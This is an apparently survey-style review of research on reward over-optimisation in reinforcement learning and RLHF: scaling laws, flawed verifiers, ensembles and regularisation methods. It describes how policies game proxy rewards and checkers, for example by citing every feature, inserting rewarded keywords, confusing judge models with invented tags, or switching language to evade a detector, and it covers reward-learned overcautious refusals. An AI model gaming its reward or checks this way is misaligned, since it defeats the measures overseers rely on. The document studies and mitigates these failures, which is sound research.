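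For a single reply to a prompt, Laidlaw and colleagues show that occupancy and action penalties are equivalent, because the whole reply counts as one action. The developer also knows the exact probability of any reply under both policies, so no discriminator is needed. But χ² divergence grows very quickly with the length of the reply. Suppose training changes each token's probabilities slightly and independently, with a χ² of 0.01 per token. After 500 tokens, the KL divergence is only about 2.5, but χ² is about 144 because 1 + χ² multiplies from token to token. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward, the proxy would have to rise by more than 5.2 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the true reward. For long replies, the χ² penalty may still be useful in practice, but it will often fail to guarantee an improvement.

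The chatbot experiments are limited evidence on this. Liu and colleagues used a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter stand-in for the true reward. The stand-in is itself a reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on their own stand-in because they found that a policy could exploit it with enough optimisation. Liu and colleagues also report that their method had a better worst-case return than an ensemble, which combines several reward models.

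Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between action and occupancy penalties to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. For example, a coding agent that searches the web slightly more often at each step could rely on published fixes much more often. None of the five environments includes such an agent.

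## Experiments on optimising a reward model too far

The guarantees for correlated proxies give a lower bound on the true reward, but they don't show how it changes during training. Researchers can observe this by choosing a scorer that a computer can run and treating its output as the true, or gold, reward. They then make a proxy, either by writing a flawed version of the scorer by hand or by training a model on a sample of its judgements. The policy trains only on the proxy, while the researchers score its outputs with both. Over-optimisation begins when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

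### Nine flawed rewards in simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote their proxies by hand. They trained policies in traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and in the Atari game Riverraid, using nine flawed rewards of three types:

- A misweighted proxy includes the right qualities but gives one of them the wrong weight. For example, it penalises hard acceleration too little.
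- An ontological error replaces one quantity with another that is meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- An error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

The researchers varied the size of the policy's neural network by factors of 100 to 10,000. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological errors and the only error of scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the three types of error by how dangerous they are.

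In four of the five cases, the drop was sudden and came with a new kind of behaviour. When the proxy was average speed, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to block the ramp, like the policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on speed alone. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have foreseen this. But three of these four drops were in the traffic simulator and one was in the pandemic simulator, so the evidence for suddenness comes from only two environments.

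Other increases in capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulator, and more frequent virus testing lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulator. In the Atari game, longer training on a misweighted proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, including some where the true reward fell. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, so a developer who measures it on early behaviour, as the worst-case methods require, will tend to overestimate how well the proxy works later. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

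### A large reward model as the standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied proxy rewards learned from comparisons. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the answer this model scored higher as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

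They optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the policy's own. The KL divergence between the two is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

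With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·ln d)

The constant α sets the early rise and β sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n is 0.75 at a KL of 1, peaks at 1 at a KL of 4, falls back to 0.75 at 9 and reaches zero at 16. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain always returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

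Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data alone. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes.

Larger reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and β fell steadily as size increased. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and move the peak from a KL of 7.4 to about 20. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

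Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger one did not over-optimise sooner, though it started higher and gained less. In the simulator results, by contrast, larger policy networks often did worse. One possible reason is that the simulator policies learned their behaviour from the flawed reward, whereas the language models could already write good answers. Two sizes of language model are too few to settle how policy size affects over-optimisation.

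Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then expected to score 1 point above average on the gold score, so selecting for the proxy still raises the gold score. A fall requires errors that get worse as the outputs become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this sort to account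 for most of β.

### Later tests of the rise and fall

The same pattern appears in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues report that Rafailov and others found similar declines at high KL. *RePO* (2025) fitted the formulas to another direct method, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold score, and also found a rise followed by a fall.

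Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training should reduce over-optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds add β·d·ln k to the final gain. The second round would add 0.69·β·d and the fourth only 0.29·β·d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold reward model and found that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained.

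Scores on an independent measure don't always fall over the length of a normal training run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used an independent medical benchmark to compare policies trained with a weak judge to policies trained with a strong one. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still rising at the end of training.

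*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome of optimisation depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, not on its average accuracy. This is plausible because optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common. A proxy could reliably identify bad answers and still be useless for choosing among good ones.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

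√(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, K is the divergence budget, and the logarithm is natural. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

Their theory, whose setup resembles that of Marklund and colleagues, describes a large collection of possible answers. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among suitable answers without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. An informed policy can use the results of the M comparisons, and the theory gives two upper limits on how much more than μ this policy can earn.

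The limit from divergence follows from how rare very good answers are under the reference policy:

1. If R is the reward of an answer from the reference policy, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive number t.
2. A general inequality limits what a change of policy can achieve. If the new policy's divergence is K, its average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of e^f.
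3. Setting f = t(R − μ) gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t. The value that makes the right-hand side smallest is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from data follows from how few answers the comparisons can cover:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt.
2. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one earns μ on average and adds nothing.
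3. The policy therefore can't do better than choose the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt. Let Z be that answer's advantage over μ, or zero if none is above average.
4. The quantity e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over these answers. Its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
5. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
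6. The best choice of t gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the upper bound. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. They take about √(2M) answers and rank them by comparing every pair. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer from a random group of suitable ones, sized to fit the divergence budget. For large budgets, this comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins gives nearly the same result.

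### Setting the divergence budget

Suppose a developer increases the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and K is large enough not to be the limit. The logarithm of M rises from 9.2 to 13.8, and its square root from 3.03 to 3.72, so a hundred times as much data raises the attainable gain by about 22%. If K is only 8, the gain doesn't rise, because the divergence budget was already the limit.

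The budget should therefore be close to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For p = 1, and leaving out the small constants inside the logarithm, the rule gives:

| Comparisons | Divergence budget K | Equivalent n in best-of-n | Limit on gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2,700 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 4.3 |
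| 100,000 | 11.5 | 270,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2,700,000 | 5.3 |

A developer doesn't know p, which measures how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. If p is 1%, the budget for 10,000 comparisons is 4.6 instead of 9.2, and going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the gain by 41% instead of 22%. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one, because ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of 2.3 whatever p is. The developer still has to find a good starting value, for example by having people rate outputs at several levels of divergence.

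The theory is better at explaining why the gain in true reward is limited than why true reward then falls. If the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, a larger budget is useless but harmless, because the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy reward. A trained reward model can do worse by making confident mistakes about unusual answers.

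### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold scorer and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The answers formed 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They selected answers by best-of-n, or reweighted them to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. For each number of comparisons, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any strength of optimisation.

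They then fitted the peak to a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the results were:

| Assumed growth | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Across the ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, R² for the proposed law ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The lower values came from the combinations with noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences differed from the noiseless ones.

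The data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, so returns to more comparisons diminish sharply. The evidence for the exact form of the growth is weaker. With the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fitted the noisy labels slightly better. Tests on the larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured √(log M). The choice matters for extrapolation, because the 22% in the example would become 50% if growth were proportional to log M. The fitted curves include a free constant a, so they test only the shape of the growth, not the percentage. The example's million comparisons are also beyond the tested range.

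The number of comparisons and the variety of prompts increased together in this experiment. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from wider coverage of topics, and 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would probably have helped much less.

The rule for K has less support than the law for the gain, because the fits concern the height of the peak and not the divergence at which it occurs. Best-of-n with 8,192 answers has a KL of only about 8. If p were 1, this KL would have limited the gain from about 3,000 comparisons onward, yet the gain kept growing up to 300,000, so the rule, taken literally, requires p to be about 1% or less. The test answers were also all new, and the theory allows no gain on answers missing from the comparisons, so p has to represent everything that a reward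 model learns about similar answers. This makes the theory closer to an analogy than a description. Aouad and colleagues also note that real gold scores were not normally distributed, and they did not train any policy by reinforcement learning.

### Verifiable rewards with an exact checker

For some simple tasks, a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Researchers can then add a known fault to the checker and observe what the policy learns.

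Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of checker errors by training models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers written in a common format also only slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English caused only a delay. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

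Wrongly accepting bad answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer near the correct one, almost every attempt soon earned a reward, and improvement stopped at a mediocre level. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word but otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, so they also levelled off. When the word was "python", they wrote code they couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start of training and whether it usually accompanies correct answers.

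The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different measure in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They asked a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program depends on ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered to each decision. The true reward measured how closely the model's cited reasons matched those features.

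The model's true reward started at 0.731. Training directly on the true reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite nearly every feature, such as eight when three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. Another checker tested only whether the model had named the right decision. Its score reached the maximum almost at once, so 137 of 150 training steps produced no update, and the true reward drifted down to 0.714.

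Some faults did no harm. One checker used an outdated program with a rule missing, and its scores were far too low. It still ranked explanations almost correctly, and the model finished at 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. This is expected with GRPO-style training, which uses only the relative scores within a group.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. Ranking errors predicted damage, and checkers that scored too high did more damage than others with the same rate of ranking errors. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with other software and another model, but the amount of damage differed. The checker that rewarded excess citations caused a loss of 0.218 points in the original runs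 and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repetitions. Such a test may therefore help a developer choose between checkers, but not predict the size of the loss. It also depends on someone thinking to include the relevant bad behaviour, such as citing everything.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why some outside information is necessary. Suppose a checker accepts answers A and B, but B may be wrong. The checker gives the same rewards whether or not B is correct, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, so no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking fewer correct ones. The worst-case methods avoid this limit by assuming a known correlation with the true reward, which is information about correctness. Developers can also get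 such information by auditing some of the accepted answers.

In one language-model experiment, the task was to replace a string of digits according to rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This case was extreme by design, since the researchers had already taught the model to produce the wrong answers as well as correct ones. In a simpler simulation, the result depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, accuracy and reward both improved. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded period.

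### What the gold scorer leaves out

When the gold scorer is a reward model, these experiments measure the gap between two reward models. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments do not measure the gap between the gold scorer's labels and what people want. They mention an earlier robot that learned from human ratings and only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold scorer trained on such ratings would score the trick highly, so the experiment would show no over-optimisation.

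Mistakes shared by the gold scorer and the proxy make over-optimisation look less severe than it is. If both favour a confident tone, a policy that becomes falsely confident will raise both scores. All the reward models in the 2022 study used the GPT-3 architecture, which may have made shared mistakes more likely. The gold scorer can also score unusual answers wrongly, so part of a measured fall in the gold score may be due to the scorer's error.

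An exact checker removes this doubt, but only for tasks that a program can fully verify, such as arithmetic or access rules. Even then, the researcher decides what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed these roles.

A gold scorer that evaluates only the final answer also can't measure hidden effort. Unlike most of these studies, the access-control experiment scores the reasons a model cites, but it does not measure the work that produced them.

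## Experiments with reward models made harder to exploit

Larger reward models and more comparisons delay over-optimisation, but they are expensive and don't prevent it, so researchers have looked for other ways to make a reward harder to exploit. Some methods combine several reward models, and others change what one model learns from the comparisons or how the policy trains on that model's scores. Two recent methods alter the reward after the reward model has been trained. Nearly all the experiments used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

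### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which lowers the reward when the members disagree

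Suppose four of five members give a poor answer 1 point and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give a better answer 1.8. The poor answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.8. But it scores only 1 under the minimum rule, and with λ = 0.5, its variance of 4 lowers its score from 2 to 0. The better answer scores 1.8 under both of these rules because the members agree on it, so both rank it higher.

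Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with single proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Combining the proxies' scores by taking the minimum or applying the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

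In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

Taking the minimum makes sense only if the ensemble members score on the same scale, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between the scores of two answers to a prompt matters. A member could add 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing its predictions, and its score would then never be the minimum for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

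### Why shared errors survive

Eisenstein and colleagues also studied where the ensemble members' errors come from. They pretrained a language model on general text five times, with different random seeds, and trained five reward models from each copy. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. On ordinary test answers, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

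The models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected for a high score. On two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run scored each other's top-scoring answers higher than models from other runs did, so some of their errors came from pretraining. An ensemble from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than one from a single run, and both worked better than one reward model. The ensembles in the study by Coste and colleagues each came from a single pretraining run.

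Some reward hacking remained even with the more varied ensembles. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Summarisers' outputs were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the user.

None of the three rules can correct such an error. If all five members give a bad answer 3 points when it deserves 1, the mean and the minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero. More members would not help much either. Suppose each member's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of c. Averaging k members leaves this fraction of the error variance:

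c + (1 − c)/k

If the errors of an ensemble's members have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five members leaves 68% of the variance of a single member's error, and averaging a thousand still leaves 60%. Pretraining each member separately can lower the correlation, but all the members still learn from the same comparisons, so if raters regularly preferred a certain format, every member can learn that preference.

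Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, with three output layers, or heads, on one shared network. In a test with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, it reached about the same gold score as three separate models, and both did better than one ordinary proxy. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions a comparison in which giving each member its own small set of added weights worked better than giving it only its own head. The members in these designs share most of their network, so, given Eisenstein and colleagues' findings, they probably share many errors too.

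Weight averaging merges an ensemble's reward models into one by averaging their parameters. The developer still has to train several models but runs only one. According to *UMM-RM*, the merged model is more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had applied weight averaging only to models with the same pretraining, so it lacks the variety that made their own best ensembles work.

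### Separating length from quality

A developer who knows which feature raters overvalue can remove its influence on the reward. *ODIN* (2024) does this for length, using a reward model with two heads on a shared network. The heads jointly learn to predict the reward, while training makes one head's score follow the length of the response and keeps the other's independent of it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other.

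For example, a long answer might score 2 for length and 1 for content, while a short one scores 0.5 for length and 1.5 for content. The combined score favours the long answer by 3 to 2, but only because of its length. On content alone, the short answer wins by 1.5 to 1.

*ODIN* reports that its method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and produced a significantly better policy. Because long, well-formatted answers can deceive both judge models and people, the study compares policies by their whole trade-off between a judge model's score and response length. The method doesn't correct for other features that the reward model overvalues, and it may discard useful information when a question needs a long answer.

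### Filtering features through a bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove irrelevant features without naming them first. In their reward model, InfoRM, an encoder turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small decoder predicts the reward from that list alone. For each number, the encoder produces a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Training rewards correct predictions of the raters' choices, but charges for each number

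½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This penalty is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. If m is 0 and s is 1 for every response, the penalty is zero, but the decoder receives only noise. If m is 2 for one kind of response and −2 for another, with s = 0.5, the decoder can easily distinguish them, and the penalty is 2.3. A coefficient sets the weight of these penalties, so training tends to keep a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

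InfoRM's bottleneck will probably discard a quirk of wording that predicts few of the raters' choices. But it can keep information about length if raters consistently preferred long answers, because length then predicts their choices. The method therefore removes what is irrelevant to the labels, which may differ from what is irrelevant to quality. On test comparisons similar to the training data, InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model. On four less familiar benchmarks, it was 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points more accurate, depending on the benchmark and the underlying language model.

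Miao and colleagues also found that responses exploiting the reward lay far from the reference policy's responses in the bottleneck space. They measured this separation with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the reference responses have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between the two. A shift of 0.5 is then a distance of 0.5 along the first axis but 5 along the second. During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward.

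A KL penalty restricts the probability of each token, whereas this penalty allows new wording as long as the encoder represents the response as normal. It can miss an exploit that the encoder represents as normal, and it can penalise a real improvement that looks unusual. The share of responses that are statistical outliers in the encoder's space also works as a warning sign of exploitation during training, though outliers in an ordinary reward model's space did not reliably indicate it.

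The main tests used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 chose the better of two responses. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM won between 40.5% and 75.5% of comparisons with an ordinary reward model that had no KL penalty, and lost between 8.6% and 20.1%. On harmlessness prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did better than InfoRM alone for two of the four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. Once Miao and colleagues added the distance penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost against every alternative.

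The same tests indirectly compare weight averaging with a mean ensemble. In the main tests, InfoRM beat weight averaging by a wider margin than it beat the mean ensemble, for every model and prompt set. In a further test with fewer harmlessness prompts, weight averaging and an ensemble did about equally well.

GPT-4 also labeled which responses were reward hacking, using a list of known faults such as excessive caution and repetition. The experiments had no gold score, so if GPT-4 and the reward model overvalue the same style, neither the win rates nor the hacking labels will show it. The benchmark results don't have this weakness, but they show smaller gains.

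### Training towards flat optima

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the scorer as it is and change the policy's training. Their method favours a flat optimum, where the reward stays high if the policy's parameters change slightly, over a sharp one, where it drops. The argument that this keeps the proxy accurate has four steps:

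1. The gradient lists how quickly the expected reward changes with each parameter. Subtracting a multiple of its squared length from the reward steers training away from steep regions and towards flat optima.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces pairs of similar outputs with very different proxy scores.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, a proxy that gives such a pair very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them.
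4. A policy that rarely produces such pairs therefore avoids this source of error.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a minimum for the error. Let P be the share of similar pairs whose proxy scores differ by more than K, and let D be the largest true difference between similar outputs. The proxy's average prediction loss then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P

The function σ converts a gap in scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. With K = 3 and D = 0.2, the proxy predicts a probability of more than 95% when the correct probability is at most 55%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.03, compared with a total loss of 0.69 from guessing at random.

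The proof assumes continuous outputs and a normally distributed policy, neither of which describes a language model. The third step is also doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The argument covers only sharp errors. If a reward model overvalues flattery in any wording, flattery may be a flat optimum, and the method could lead the policy towards it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see this happen in their experiments.

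To estimate the penalty's effect, the method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and recalculates it on the same responses. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Writing the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole training step took about 1% longer.

Ackermann and colleagues first checked the link between flatness and accuracy on a summarising task with a gold reward model. They used reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. Between resets, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's error rose at first, then fell together. The resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no strength of ordinary KL penalty matched. Resets helped three of the four models tested and made almost no difference to the fourth.

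The table compares the explicit gradient penalty with a KL penalty for three kinds of scorer. The figures for reward models are win rates against reference answers. The other figures are percentages of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

| Scorer | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
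| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The program rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting. Without a penalty, the smaller policy focused too much on formatting, which was easier to learn. The gradient penalty gave slightly worse formatting but more correct answers, while the KL penalty held back learning.

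The judge model was given the correct answer to each problem, but the unpenalised policy learned to confuse it by adding extra brackets and invented tags. These results are the strongest evidence for the method, because the researchers could check the answers exactly. The evidence for reward models is weaker, because GPT-4.1-Nano both decided the win rates and labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models. The policies therefore scored better with the model that supplied the labels, but people might not prefer their answers.

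### Repairing the reward after training

A developer may not discover reward hacking until the model is finished. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reward the model appears to have learned, find the parts responsible for the hacking, and retrain the model without them. The method requires only responses from the model before and after reward training.

The reconstruction uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β). The reward therefore equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a constant for each prompt. If training raised one reply's probability from 1% to 5% and left another's at 10%, the first reply's reward was higher by β ln 5, or about 1.6β. The method estimates this from samples by training a network to score one response from the trained model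 above four from the earlier model.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the score into contributions from individual features, only a few of which are active in any response. The score can be split this way because the reward network's last layer is linear. The developer supplies 100 to 500 examples of known hacking. The method flags a feature if it raises the reward on these examples and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, it would flag a feature that normally adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, if that feature added an average of 0.8 on the examples.

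Beigi and colleagues tried four repairs. Three retrain the model with reinforcement learning on a reward that leaves out the flagged features, subtracts them, or caps their total. The fourth samples 16 responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one, if its flagged features contribute little.

In tests on five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals. The flagged features included restatement and needless caveats for a model that wrote padded answers, and stock refusals and hedging for an overcautious model. The table shows three of the repair results, with the gold reward taken from one experiment and the refusal rates from another.

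| Method | Gold reward | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.52 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Subtracting flagged features | 4.38 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning on selected responses | 4.12 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The comparison gives the repairs an advantage over the KL penalty, because only the repairs used labelled examples of the faults that the tests measured. The method is also limited to faults that someone has already noticed, because developers can't collect examples of a kind of hacking they haven't recognised.

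### Choosing a reward for its effect on the model

In economic theory, a principal chooses a payment rule for the behaviour it will produce, and the payment need not equal the value of the work to her. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a model with a KL penalty in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer moves first by choosing a reward between 0 and a cap B, knowing that the model will respond with the best policy under that reward and the KL penalty.

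The penalty keeps the model close to the base model's behavior, including its flaws, so the designer may do better by exaggerating her preferences. Raising the reward for one answer makes it more common and all others less common, which helps if that answer is worth more than the policy's current average and hurts if it is worth less. The best reward is therefore B for every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 for those below it, where the threshold equals the average value of the resulting policy.

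Suppose a base model gives answers worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With β = 1 and a reward cap of 3, scaling the values to rewards of 0, 1.5 and 3 produces an average value of 1.36. Rewards of 0, 0 and 3 raise the average to 1.48. Rewards of 0, 3 and 3 would lower it to 1.16, because the middle answer is worth less than the average.

This calculation assumes that the learned reward is the user's true utility. If the top answer is actually worthless, the threshold reward does more harm than the stretched one, because it makes that answer 69% of the output instead of 51%. The method mainly corrects the base model's bias. Its only protection against a faulty reward model is the cap on how far the policy can move.

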